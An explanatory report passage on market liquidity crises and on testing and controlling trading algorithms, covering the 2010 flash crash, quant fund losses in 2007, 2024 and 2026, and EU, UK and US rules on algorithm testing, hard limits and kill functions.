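CME Group objected to the focus on one customer's order. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the halt, when the market fell most steeply. It also noted that more than half of the order traded while the market was rising, and that other traders did not know the order's total size. It called the order legitimate and consistent with market practice. The company had an interest in defending its market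 and its customer, but its figures agree with those of the regulators' staff. If the algorithm sold 35,000 contracts during the fall, it sold the other 40,000, or 53%, afterwards.

The 5% figure understates the algorithm's role because total sales include every contract that trading firms passed on to each other. Net selling is a more relevant comparison because someone had to absorb it. The algorithm's 35,000 contracts slightly exceeded the entire imbalance of 33,944 that Kirilenko and colleagues measured among longer-term investors. Without the algorithm, these investors' purchases and sales would have roughly matched if everyone else had traded the same way, but many were reacting to the falling price and would have traded differently.

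The exchange's argument about the sales during the recovery is stronger. The market absorbed 40,000 contracts from the same seller while prices rose, so the size of the order cannot explain the crash by itself. The shortage of buyers mattered at least as much, and it had begun before the sale. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit" and that liquidity was already drying up by mid-afternoon (*Crash Cart*, 2010). Most plausibly, a large sale hit a weakened market, and the volume rule made the sale much faster just as the market became less able to absorb it.

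Kirilenko and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned parts of this account. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormally toxic order flow, by the VPIN measure, in the hours before the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual arbitrage between the futures and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down, which would have removed an important group of buyers. They also studied the seller's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once against waiting bids. This contradicts the data firm Nanex's claim that the seller never sent such orders, which would mean that the algorithm only added to the supply on offer and did not itself use up bids.

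In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, in order to mislead other traders. They alleged that his false sell orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea does not settle how much he contributed, since the large sale and the shortage of buyers are well documented independently of his case. The case does complicate using depth instead of volume to measure liquidity, because some orders in the book may be intended to deceive.

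### Did high-frequency firms change their behaviour?

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether each group of traders changed its behaviour during the crash by relating its purchases and sales, second by second, to price changes in the same second and the previous twenty. High-frequency traders normally bought as prices rose and sold as they fell. During the fall on 6 May, only one of their estimated coefficients on price changes differed significantly from normal, and a joint test detected no change. Market makers, who normally buy as prices fall, changed their pattern.

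The high-frequency firms' usual pattern still did some harm. On the days before the crash, they made 34% of the sales that hit the best bid. They made 55% of the last 100 contract sales before the best bid fell, but only 15% of the first 100 afterwards. They were evidently good at selling just before the price dropped, and they behaved similarly on 6 May. But prices seem to have moved further after their sales that day and taken longer to recover. A trading policy can therefore do more damage in a crisis without changing, because the market around it has become more fragile.

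In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In the abstract of the published version, they claim only that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change. The evidence for this narrower claim is limited because the fall lasted less than fourteen minutes and the data contain only completed trades. The researchers could not directly observe whether firms cancelled their bids or stopped replacing them, although the withdrawal of bids is central to explaining the crash.

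### April 2025: twice the volume and a third of the depth

The same market came under stress again after President Trump announced new tariffs on 2 April 2025. On 7 April, E-mini volume was about twice its first-quarter average, according to CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth*. Yet the number of contracts waiting at the three best prices in mid-morning had fallen by about 77% in two weeks, with a drop of 27% in the first week and 68% in the second. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* used the ten best prices on each side and found a larger decline.

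The cost of trading also rose. The exchange measured it as the range of prices within a single second, for a given amount of trading. Just after the stock market opened, a second with $59 million of trading had a price range of 2.1 basis points in the week of 17 March and 5.4 on 7 April. The average value traded per day rose by 31% between that week and the week of 7 April. If volatility had not changed, the square-root law would therefore have predicted that the cost would fall from 2.1 to about 1.8 basis points. A model that treated volume as liquidity would again have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

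A model that also used volatility would have done much better. The exchange's version of the square-root law includes the spread and a volatility forecast taken from option prices. For the week of 7 April, the worst week, it predicted an average cost of 3.8 basis points, about a fifth below the 4.8 that the exchange observed. Only six weeks of data are available to judge it, but most of the increase was predictable from information that traders had at the time.

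CME Group argues that depth can mislead too, because market makers may refill a thin book very quickly. The figures partly support this. The cost rose by a factor of 2.6, but it would have more than quadrupled if it were inversely proportional to depth. However, the exchange naturally prefers measures that make its market look liquid, and market makers can stop refilling the book at any moment.

US government bonds showed a similar pattern. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Fed's blog, measured price impact by how far prices moved in a minute for each $100 million of net buying or selling. For ten-year notes, price impact peaked around 9 April 2025, as it had in the crises of March 2020 and March 2023. Federal Reserve data show that the depth of that market was nearly as low in April 2025 as in those two crises. Dobrev, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Order Flow Imbalances and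 Amplification of Price Movements*, explain that rising volatility leads market makers to reduce their risk just when other investors need to trade to adjust their portfolios. They recommend monitoring large one-directional order flow, which total volume does not reveal.

Neither market had another flash crash. Yung reported in *Treasury Market Trading Stayed Orderly In April* that the Federal Reserve judged bond trading to have "remained orderly", although the Fed's assessment used information only up to 11 April. Liquidity recovered quickly after the US government withdrew part of the tariff increases and stayed fairly stable until at least February 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (2026).

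Very little is known about the part algorithms played in April 2025. Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the events of 2010 because they had confidential records with account identifiers. There appears to be no comparable public study of the 2025 events, and ordinary order book data do not show whether an order came from a person, a fixed rule or a learned agent. If a bank's learned agent sold too fast that month because volume was high, the bank would know from its own trading costs, but outsiders could not tell.

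## Quantitative funds in August 2007 and February 2024

A fund can lose heavily when other funds that hold the same shares have to sell. This probably happened to US quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 and to Chinese ones in February 2024. These funds choose their positions with statistical models, and they can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. There is no public evidence that a learned model caused either crisis. But both episodes are relevant to learned agents because firms that train models on similar data may end up with similar positions, a problem known as crowding.

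### Three days in August 2007

The hardest-hit funds were market-neutral. They owned some shares and had sold short an equal value of others, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Gains and losses from a move in the whole market should then roughly cancel out. On 7 and 8 August 2007, these funds lost a great deal of money even though the S&P 500 rose. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

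Funds do not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that resembles some of theirs. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The weight of share i is

weight = −(1/N) × (Rᵢ − R̄)

where N is the number of shares, Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and R̄ is the average return of all N shares. Suppose there are four shares, which returned 3%, 1%, −1% and −3% yesterday. With $100 on each side, the strategy sells short $75 of the first and $25 of the second, and buys $25 of the third and $75 of the fourth. If half of each move reverses today, it earns $2.50. If each share instead moves half as far again in the same direction, it loses $2.50. The strategy therefore makes money when prices bounce back and loses when somebody keeps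 selling yesterday's losers.

Khandani and Lo applied the rule to all US shares priced between $5 and $2,000. The table shows its returns at leverage of 2:1 and 8:1. Leverage here is the total value of the long and short positions divided by the fund's capital. At 2:1, a fund needs $100 of capital to hold $100 on each side. At 8:1 it needs $25, so every gain or loss is four times as large relative to its capital.

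| Day | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on how much the strategy's returns varied in 2006. Real funds also lost money. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, cite press reports that a Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

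The leverage of 8:1 is plausible but was not measured. The strategy's average daily return at 2:1 had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, before trading costs, probably because more funds were competing for the same profits. A fund would have needed leverage of almost 8:1 in 2006 to earn what it had earned at 2:1 in 1998. According to Khandani and Lo, ratios between 4:1 and 10:1 were common.

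### Losing money on a sound forecast

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large market-neutral funds closed their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it owns and buying back those it has sold short. The first group fell and the second rose, so every fund with similar positions lost on both. Some then cut their own positions, either from caution or because they had reached their lenders' limits, and caused further losses. When the selling stopped, prices largely returned to their earlier levels.

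Suppose a model correctly estimates that a share trading at $48 will be worth $50 in a month. If another holder has to sell and pushes the price down to $45, the forecast can still be correct, and the share is now a better purchase. But a fund with leverage of 8:1, split equally between long and short positions, owns shares worth four times its capital. If those shares all fall by the same 6.25% and its short positions do not change in value, the fund loses a quarter of its capital and may have to sell before prices recover.

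Funds that follow the same strategy can lose money together even if its forecast contains no information. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and sells short every share with an even one. If a large fund abandons the strategy, everyone else who follows it loses money.

Leverage makes the process much worse because a fund that wants to keep a constant ratio has to trade after every loss. If its positions lose a fraction r on each side's value, its capital falls by (L/2) × r, where L is the leverage ratio. To return to the same ratio it has to reduce its total positions by

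cut = L × (L/2) × r = L²r/2

for each dollar of capital it started with. After the 1.16% loss on 7 August, a fund at 2:1 with $100 of capital had to close positions worth about $2.30, while a fund at 8:1 had to close $37. Four times the leverage leads to sixteen times the forced trading.

The funds' forecasts of risk were flawed, even if their forecasts of returns were sound. Khandani and Lo argue that the funds' models may have failed by treating volatility and market impact as properties of the shares alone, when both also depended on how many other funds would sell. The strategies had been profitable with little volatility, which seemed to justify high leverage.

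### What trading records added

Khandani and Lo (2008) imitated a market maker by applying the same contrarian rule to five-minute returns, using individual trades in about 1,500 US shares. The average return on each five-minute position was +4.3 basis points on 3 August, −1.3 on 6 August and −18.7 on 8 August. It did not become positive again until 14 August. They infer that funds acting as market makers lost money on the first two days and then withdrew, leaving fewer buyers for the remaining sales.

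Positions based on the price moves of 8 August lost 4.0% by the end of the next day but had gained 8.2% after five days. Anyone with enough capital to hold these positions for five days could have earned that gain by buying from the funds that had to sell.

The trading records also showed earlier signs of stress. Portfolios built on standard measures of a cheap share, such as a low price relative to earnings, declined steadily throughout July. By 26 July, estimated market impact had risen by half since the start of the month. Under Khandani and Lo's formula, which uses the logarithm of the trade's value, a $5,000 trade then moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. The logarithm accounts for much of the gap between those amounts, but market impact had clearly risen.

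Khandani and Lo stress that all this evidence is indirect. They had no data on funds' holdings or borrowing, and could not tell whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to take less risk.

### China's "quant quake"

Chinese quantitative funds had beaten the market for three years when small companies' shares began to slump in early 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied*, products meant to slightly beat the CSI 500 index while tracking it, at managers with more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) each, trailed it by an average of 12 percentage points in the two weeks to 8 February. They were 11.3 points behind for the year to that date, so they had been about level with the index before those two weeks.

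The funds' letters to investors give a fairly consistent account of what happened:

1. Small companies' shares had become expensive compared with large companies' shares in 2023. Many funds held them, including some whose products were supposed to track an index of larger companies.
2. When small companies' shares fell, some investors asked for their money back, and the funds sold more.
3. The falls triggered losses on "snowballs", derivatives that pay a high return unless an index drops below a set level. Brokers who had sold these products dumped index futures.
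4. Market-neutral funds had sold index futures short to hedge their shares. The brokers' selling made this hedge more expensive, and funds with leverage of up to 300% closed positions. They sold more small companies' shares as they did so.
5. State-backed funds bought exchange-traded funds that follow the main indexes, and regulators restricted short selling and sales by certain leveraged products.

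The last step stabilised the market but hurt the funds further. In the week to 8 February the CSI 500 rose almost 13%, and only 11% of mainland stocks rose more. High-Flyer, a large quantitative manager, told investors that its products often held more than 2,000 stocks each and would inevitably trail an index in such conditions.

Leveraged market-neutral products had a worse problem because they owned small companies' shares and had sold the index short. Suppose a fund with 100 yuan of capital owns shares worth 300 and has sold index futures worth 300. If its shares rise by 1% and the index by 13%, it gains 3 yuan on the shares and loses 39 on the futures, a net loss of 36% of its capital. *How China's equities intervention caused a quant fund quake* attributes the collapse of this trade to the state purchases.

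The authorities then became stricter. After the Lunar New Year holiday, the exchanges suspended Lingjun, another large manager, from trading for three days (Caixin's *China Quant Funds in Firing Line Over Stock Market Volatility* (2024)). The government also banned major institutions from selling more than they bought at the open and close of each day, according to Macau Daily Times (2024). Older training data contained no examples of trading under either measure.

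It is not known which of these funds used machine learning. Bloomberg refers to "computer models trained with historical data", which could mean a neural network or a simple regression. New Straits Times (2024) describes High-Flyer and a smaller firm, Baiont, only as using mathematical and statistical techniques. High-Flyer probably used machine learning, since its head, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the AI company DeepSeek. But High-Flyer blamed the breadth of its holdings for the loss in its letter, and outsiders cannot tell whether a learned forecast contributed.

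### Overfitting, crowding or leverage?

A simple equation helps to separate the three explanations. If a fund's overlap with the funds that are selling is c, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical positions, its loss as a share of capital is roughly

loss = (L/2) × (e + c × k)

Here e is the loss from the model's own mistakes, including overfitting, and k is the loss that the selling causes to an identical portfolio, both measured at 2:1 leverage. Suppose two funds at 2:1 have overlaps of 0.2 and 0.8 and lose 1% and 2.5% respectively. If e is the same for both, e is 0.5% and k is 2.5%, so most of the second fund's loss comes from crowding. At 8:1, the same funds would lose 4% and 10%.

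To distinguish overfitting from crowding, an investigator would need each fund's positions and leverage, which its lenders have and regulators could request. Even with that data, the two could be hard to tell apart, because models that overfit the same history will also hold the same positions. The best evidence is then how prices move afterwards. Prices should recover after a forced sale, whereas a pattern that was only an accident of the training data should not return.

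The evidence strongly suggests that crowding caused the August 2007 losses and that leverage turned a moderate loss into a dangerous one. The contrarian rule dates from 1990 and has no parameters fitted to later data, so overfitting cannot explain its losses. It also had no unusual losses in August 1998, when the fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing and other markets were short of liquidity. By 2007, far more money followed such strategies. According to Time, Cliff Asness of AQR, whose funds were briefly caught in the episode, also cited the size of the moves as evidence of forced selling rather than bad stock picking. He had an interest in that conclusion, but the rebound supports it. However, the funds' own models remain secret, and some may have been overfit.

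The Chinese case is less clear. Ziang Fang of the investment firm Man Group blamed crowding and leverage and compared the episode to 2007 (South China Morning Post). But the funds' earlier success may have depended on small companies' shares doing well. Subtracting the return of a small-company index from each fund's past returns would show how much of its apparent skill was a bet on small companies. The market-neutral products seem to have done most of the borrowing, and if so, leverage cannot directly explain the 12-point shortfall. It could have contributed indirectly, because the market-neutral products' forced sales lowered the prices of shares that the index-tracking products also held.

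The state's intervention does not fit neatly into any of the three. When a large buyer purchases an index for political reasons, the relation between a model's inputs and future returns changes, which is concept shift. Mingxi Capital, another Chinese manager, wrote that its models "switched from doing it right to getting it wrong repeatedly", which could have happened even with a perfectly fitted model.

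Researchers can look for crowding before a crisis if they know the strategy. Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues (2020), in *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding*, calculated the trades that an investor following momentum (buying recent winners and selling recent losers) would make each day. They compared these with the balance of buying and selling in about 1,600 US shares. The correlation was only about 1%, but it was statistically significant and rose between 2012 and 2018. They estimated that the market impact of similar investors had removed nearly all the profit from a simple version of the strategy. The method would be hard to apply to learned agents, because outsiders have no formula for calculating their trades.

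### Would switching the models off have helped?

The returns of the contrarian strategy give a rough answer for August 2007. The table assumes a fund that starts Tuesday morning with $100 and leverage of 8:1, and restores that leverage every evening unless it cuts its positions. The table leaves out the cost of closing positions, which would have been high that week.

| Decision | Capital on Friday evening |
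|---|---|
| Close everything on Tuesday evening | $95 |
| Close everything on Wednesday evening | $85 |
| Halve positions on Wednesday evening | $89 |
| Close everything on Thursday evening | $75 |
| Keep trading | $93 |

Only a fund that stopped after the first day did better than one that kept trading. Stopping on Thursday evening, when the case for it would have seemed strongest, was the worst choice. Real funds' results fit this pattern. Khandani and Lo report that short-term investors who reduced their risk during August suffered most, while many long-term investors made money that month.

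But nobody knew on Thursday that prices would rebound. If the strategy had lost another 11.43% on each of the next two days, the fund that kept trading would have had $59 left, compared with $75 for the one that stopped. One rebound is not enough evidence that staying in is the right policy, and a fund that had reached its lenders' limits could not have stayed in anyway.

A fund that switches off a model can either keep its existing positions without placing new orders or close them. Keeping them would have let the fund benefit from any rebound, while closing them added to the selling that was hurting everyone else.

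The Chinese managers responded differently. Yanfu, which ran more than 10 billion yuan, did not change its models and reported that the excess returns of some products had "rebounded significantly" on 8 February. Qilin and Lingjun told investors that they had upgraded their models over the holiday. No published comparison shows which approach worked better. Quantitative funds trading mainland shares lost an average of 8.6% in the first half of 2024 (The Express Tribune, 2024). By a different count, they had already lost 7.2% in January (Bloomberg, *Quant Hedge Funds Suffered Rare Losses in China’s Stock Meltdown*, 2024), so the average fund seems not to have made up its January losses by the summer. These figures include the general fall in share prices, so they are a poor measure of the models' quality.

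### AI funds in February 2018

In one earlier episode, the funds did describe themselves as using AI. In February 2018, when US shares had their first large fall in two years, a Eurekahedge index of about 15 hedge funds that used AI and machine learning fell by 7.3%, its worst monthly result since it began in 2011. A broader hedge fund index fell by 2.4%, as Bloomberg's *Robot takeover stalls in worst slump for AI funds on record* reports.

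Strategists at JPMorgan said AI funds had become more crowded and the loss had probably forced them to sell, which made the market fall further. The strategists seem to have inferred the forced selling from the size of the loss, so this is weak evidence. Nigol Koulajian, who managed a rival fund, thought developers had overfitted their models to a calm, rising market.

One of JPMorgan's figures fits both views. Over the previous year, the AI funds' returns had a correlation of about 80% with those of funds that follow price trends. Different learning methods may have learned the same pattern in a market that had mostly gone up, and all of them would have lost money when it reversed. But the index covers few funds, whose methods varied, and it does not show their positions.

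Kakushadze (2020) wrote in *Quant Bust 2020* that many market-neutral quantitative portfolios suffered severe losses during the pandemic, although most hedge funds by then used sophisticated machine learning. Without data on which funds used machine learning and how, this does not show whether learned models did better or worse than others.

### The losses of July and October 2026

Reports on the fund losses of 2026 mostly attribute them to crowding and leverage, not learned models. Goldman Sachs estimated that funds trading by algorithm were up 14.4% for the year on 22 June but only 10.8% by early July (CNA, *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, 2026). Many had bet against popular shares in crowded trades. Human stock pickers lost 2.2% over the same period, so they made some of the same mistakes.

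Much of the leverage belonged to small investors in South Korea. On 27 May the Korean exchange listed sixteen leveraged funds tied to two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Their assets reached 14 trillion won within three weeks, according to *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026). Such funds follow a fixed rule that amplifies price moves even if no model makes a bad forecast. Suppose a fund has net assets of 100 and owns shares worth 200. If the shares fall by 5%, it has net assets of 90 and shares worth 190, so it must sell shares worth 10 to return to a ratio of two.

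Hedgeweek reports that a High-Flyer fund lost 15.7% in the week to 17 July, apparently in the same sell-off. The fund aimed to beat an index of smaller Chinese companies, and its losses again came from small companies and popular trades that reversed. The fund was still exposed to a similar risk, despite any changes High-Flyer had made to its models since 2024.

October was worse for the industry as a whole. Hedge funds lost 3% on average, according to figures from the consultancy PivotalPath in newmoney's *Βαριές απώλειες για Marshall Wace και Millennium από το sell-off στην AI* (2026). The use of models evidently did not determine which funds lost money. At Marshall Wace, a large London manager, the strategy based on data and models lost 3.6%, while the one run by human managers lost 5.4%. Among other quantitative funds, Quantedge gained 7.2%, and a D.E. Shaw fund that combines computer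 and human decisions gained 0.7% (cash.ch (2026)).

Sources disagree about whether the funds made the market worse. Hindustan Times says they were not to blame for the fall on 5 November because they had little left to sell by then. Goldman Sachs said in Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026) that their selling had contributed to the recent turmoil. Both could be right if the funds did most of their selling before 5 November.

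### Would learned agents act alike?

In the warnings that accompanied the July losses, financial authorities said more about hedge funds than about learned agents. CNA reports that the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the Bank for International Settlements were worried about high share prices and hedge funds' growing role in adding to volatility. Danielsson and Uthemann's warning that a few vendors might supply similar AI systems to everybody is more relevant to learned agents, but it is based on theory.

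August 2007 provides some evidence that similar models can act alike, but not that learned ones will. Khandani and Lo point out that quantitative managers found the same patterns because they applied similar methods to the same historical data. Many also bought their risk models from the same few suppliers. Learned agents trained on public prices would have the same overlap in data, and agents built on the same commercial model could have an overlap like the one in risk models.

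An agent trained on one firm's private order flow might differ more from its rivals, which would reduce crowding. A supervisor could test this by giving several firms' agents the same simulated order book and measuring how often they sold together. The test would have to include the firms' risk limits, because these can force traders to sell at the same time even if they chose their positions independently. Many hedge funds with several independent teams require a team to start closing positions after losing 5%, and may shut it down after it loses 7.5%. In October 2026 these limits forced sales across teams whose trades were supposed to be unrelated.

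## The European Union's testing rules for trading algorithms

EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to set risk limits and to test their algorithms before using them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since January 2018, sets out the details. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. The same rules apply whether a person wrote the algorithm or it learned from data. The only algorithms exempt from the testing requirements are those that choose investments but leave people to place the orders by hand.

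### From the test system to the live market

Before using a new algorithm, a firm must establish a testing method that ensures the algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and "continues to work effectively in stressed market conditions". This requirement comes closest to addressing distribution shift, but the regulation does not define a stressed market or set a standard for working effectively. A firm testing the agent with 100,000 shares to sell could simulate stress by doubling the spread or by removing nine tenths of the depth. It could judge the agent by whether it finishes within the hour or by how much the sale costs, so the same agent could pass one version of the test and fail another.

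The firm must run these tests on a system separate from its live trading. It must also check that the algorithm works with the exchange's technology, for example that it reads price data correctly. Someone chosen by senior management must then approve the launch.

The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. The European Commission wants these limits to be cautious at first, with closer monitoring. Starting small lets the firm find programming errors without risking much money, but it reveals little about market impact. Under the square-root law, a pilot order of 1,000 shares moves the price only a tenth as far as the full order of 100,000, or 0.8 cents instead of 8. Ordinary price changes would hide this effect, and a pilot lasting a few calm weeks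 would not include a crisis.

Every year, the firm reviews all its algorithms and controls. Risk managers write a report, internal auditors check it and senior management has to approve it. The firm must then correct any faults. A model can go out of date long before the next yearly review. The random forest that Cartea and colleagues tested on the foreign-exchange broker's trades was already getting worse after a few weeks.

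### What the stress test measures

As part of the annual review, the European Commission requires a firm to stress-test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that it handled in the previous six months. A firm whose peaks were 3 million messages and 40 million shares would test its systems with 6 million messages and 80 million shares. The regulation does not specify whether a peak is for a day, a minute or a second. A system that can handle 6 million messages spread over a day might fail if 50,000 arrive in one second.

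Load testing is useful because activity often jumps in a crisis, and an overloaded system might trade on old prices or cancel its orders too late. Volume in S&P 500 futures doubled in April 2025, for example. But depth fell sharply at the same time, and doubling the volume in a test does not reproduce the drop in depth.

The extra load can even increase liquidity. If a firm created it by duplicating every order in a recorded trading day, the number of shares that buyers want in the small order book near the beginning would double. The table compares the doubled book with one in which buyers have cancelled the two largest bids.

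| Order book | Shares bid for | Result of selling 100 shares at once |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 491 | Average price of 585.18 |
| Every order duplicated | 982 | Average price of 585.26 |
| Two largest bids cancelled | 41 | 41 shares sold, 59 left over |

The seller gets a better price in the load test than on the ordinary day. An agent that always sold 100 shares at once would pass the test if the computers kept up, even though it would use up every visible bid in the third row.

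The test can also fail to detect a change in clients. In the earlier example, the foreign-exchange broker received only 40% more trades when its rivals widened their quotes, but it began to lose money. A system that had passed a test at twice its usual load would process those trades without error and still lose money.

The six-month window can also miss a firm's busiest period. A firm that tests every January uses peaks from July to December, so its tests would have left out both March 2020 and April 2025. If its peak was 10 million messages in March and 3 million in the autumn, the January test would use 6 million, twice the autumn peak but less than the firm handled in March.

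The load tests are a minimum. The regulation also refers to "market stresses" in this context, and firms must separately check that an algorithm works in stressed markets, so a firm that tested only its capacity would probably not comply. But the regulation sets numbers only for load, which makes the load tests the easiest for a supervisor to check.

### When retraining counts as a material change

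A firm must test an algorithm again after a substantial update. It must also record when it made each material change to its software, what the change was, and who made and approved it. The regulation does not define "substantial update" or "material change", but the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interpreted both terms in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing, which is not legally binding, describes a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. It lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again.

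This is fairly easy to apply to a model that a firm retrains every three months, since the firm can treat each version as a new algorithm. It is harder to apply to a model that learns continuously. The network that Cartea and colleagues built updated itself after the outcome of every trade, about 5,500 times a day. If a share-trading agent did the same and every update counted as material, somebody would have to approve 5,500 changes a day. If no single update counted as material, the agent could change completely without a new test.

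ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an agent sells 8,300 shares every five minutes, and each day's learning raises this amount by 0.5%. After 250 trading days it sells about 28,900 every five minutes, 3.5 times as many. A firm that retests after a 5% change would never retest if it compared each day's agent with the previous day's, but it would retest on the tenth day if it compared the agent with the last fully tested version.

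A firm could automate this comparison by giving the current agent and the last tested version the same simulated order books every evening and measuring how much their orders differ. If the difference were too large, the tested version would trade until someone had examined the new one. The order books would have to include nearly empty ones, because two versions that act alike in a calm market can act differently in a crisis. The firm would also need to test the learning rule, for example by checking how much a few hundred extreme trades can change the agent. ESMA does not prescribe such a procedure, but the procedure would fit the aim of its warning.

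If a firm retrains its agent on the first few days of data from a crisis, requiring a new test also delays the improved version when it is most useful. Meanwhile, the old version can keep trading without a new test because nobody has changed it, even if concept shift has made its forecasts wrong. ESMA does expect firms to retest their order limits after a major change in market conditions that could make the limits ineffective. That helps contain a bad agent, but it doesn't test the agent's decisions.

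ESMA's other advice on AI mainly concerns oversight. It recommends that national supervisors check how firms' annual reviews take AI into account, and says firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. JPMorgan might have found this difficult with its DNA system, since it replaced the system with models that were easier to explain. ESMA also wants firms to consider the risks of signals from reinforcement learning and neural networks when they set their order limits. The EU's separate AI Act does not classify algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, but the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

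### Supervision in Britain and the United States

The UK kept the EU's trading rules when it left the union, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money apply them. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate controls on orders, but the quality of their simulations varied. Firms used invented scenarios, past periods of market stress, or both. The better firms quickly added each new period of stress to their test data. Some other firms' simulations lacked sophistication or did not appear to cover a wide range of conditions.

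Adding recent crises clearly improves on testing with calm data, but a replay still leaves out how the market would have reacted to the agent. The FCA does not report how many firms had weak simulations or how their algorithms performed in them, so its review is evidence about testing practices but not about robustness. The FCA also found that some firms had not clearly documented what counts as a material change, while others checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA used attestations with two firms to make sure they made progress. Banks in the UK also have to consider SS5/18, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on algorithmic trading. Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo trading* describes the statement as setting out prudential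 and operational expectations.

US bank regulators have issued guidance on models of all kinds. For fifteen years the main document was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April 2026 and is mostly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and a third regulator, says that it contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it. The consultancy KPMG explains that regulators can still criticise a bank if insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

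The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). A neural network that only forecasts prices therefore seems to be covered. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a learned agent that places its own orders, because a bank might regard it as agentic. The regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI. The guidance is for banks, so it does not apply to hedge funds or independent trading firms.

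### Limits that work whatever the model does

A hard limit works without a forecast. An agent that can sell at most 1,000 contracts a minute can sell at most 13,000 in thirteen minutes, whatever it has learned. In the flash crash of 2010, such a limit would have cut the large seller's sales before the trading halt from about 35,000 contracts to 13,000 or fewer. No test can cover every market in which a learned agent might trade, which is a strong argument for hard limits.

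The European Commission requires firms to check orders before they reach the market. They must limit the size and value of each order and the number of messages. Another control switches off a strategy after a set number of repetitions and keeps it off until a designated person turns it back on. Under ESMA's guidance, traders may not override a hard limit on their own or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

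An execution agent splits large orders into smaller ones, so limits on single orders are not enough. If a fault made the agent send its order for 8,300 shares 20 times, each order would pass a limit of 10,000 shares, but the agent would sell 166,000 shares instead of 100,000. ESMA therefore expects firms to compare the running total with the size of the original order. This check would catch the fault, but it would not have slowed the seller in 2010, who intended to sell 75,000 contracts.

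Firms must also use price collars, which block orders outside a set price range. Suppose a collar blocks any sale more than 2% below the latest price. An agent could still make ten sales, each 1.9% below the last, and finish 17.5% lower. For this reason, the regulation requires collars that apply over a period of time as well as to each order. If the firm also blocked sales more than 5% below the price an hour earlier, it would stop the third sale.

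A limit that suits a normal market may be much too loose in a thin one. Just before the halt in 2010, the bids left in the book totaled only slightly more than 1,000 contracts. The European Commission requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits for changes in liquidity, and ESMA considers it good practice to update order controls during the day according to the firm's measured market impact. But if the impact estimate and the agent were both fitted to data from calm markets, a limit based on that estimate can fail for the same reason as the agent. A firm can avoid part of this problem by letting the estimate tighten the limit but never raise it above a fixed maximum.

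The regulation also requires the responsible trader and an independent risk team to monitor algorithms while they trade. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Even in five seconds, an algorithm selling 9% of volume at the busiest point of the flash crash would have sold about 414 contracts, worth some $23 million. Automatic limits therefore have to contain the damage until somebody reacts.

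A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders as a last resort. Cancelling orders leaves existing positions in place, so if a firm stops the execution agent halfway through, its client still has 50,000 shares to sell. The regulation therefore requires a plan for managing what remains, such as giving the order to a human trader. If other firms have stopped buying by then, the human trader will also find it hard to sell.

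### When many firms stop together

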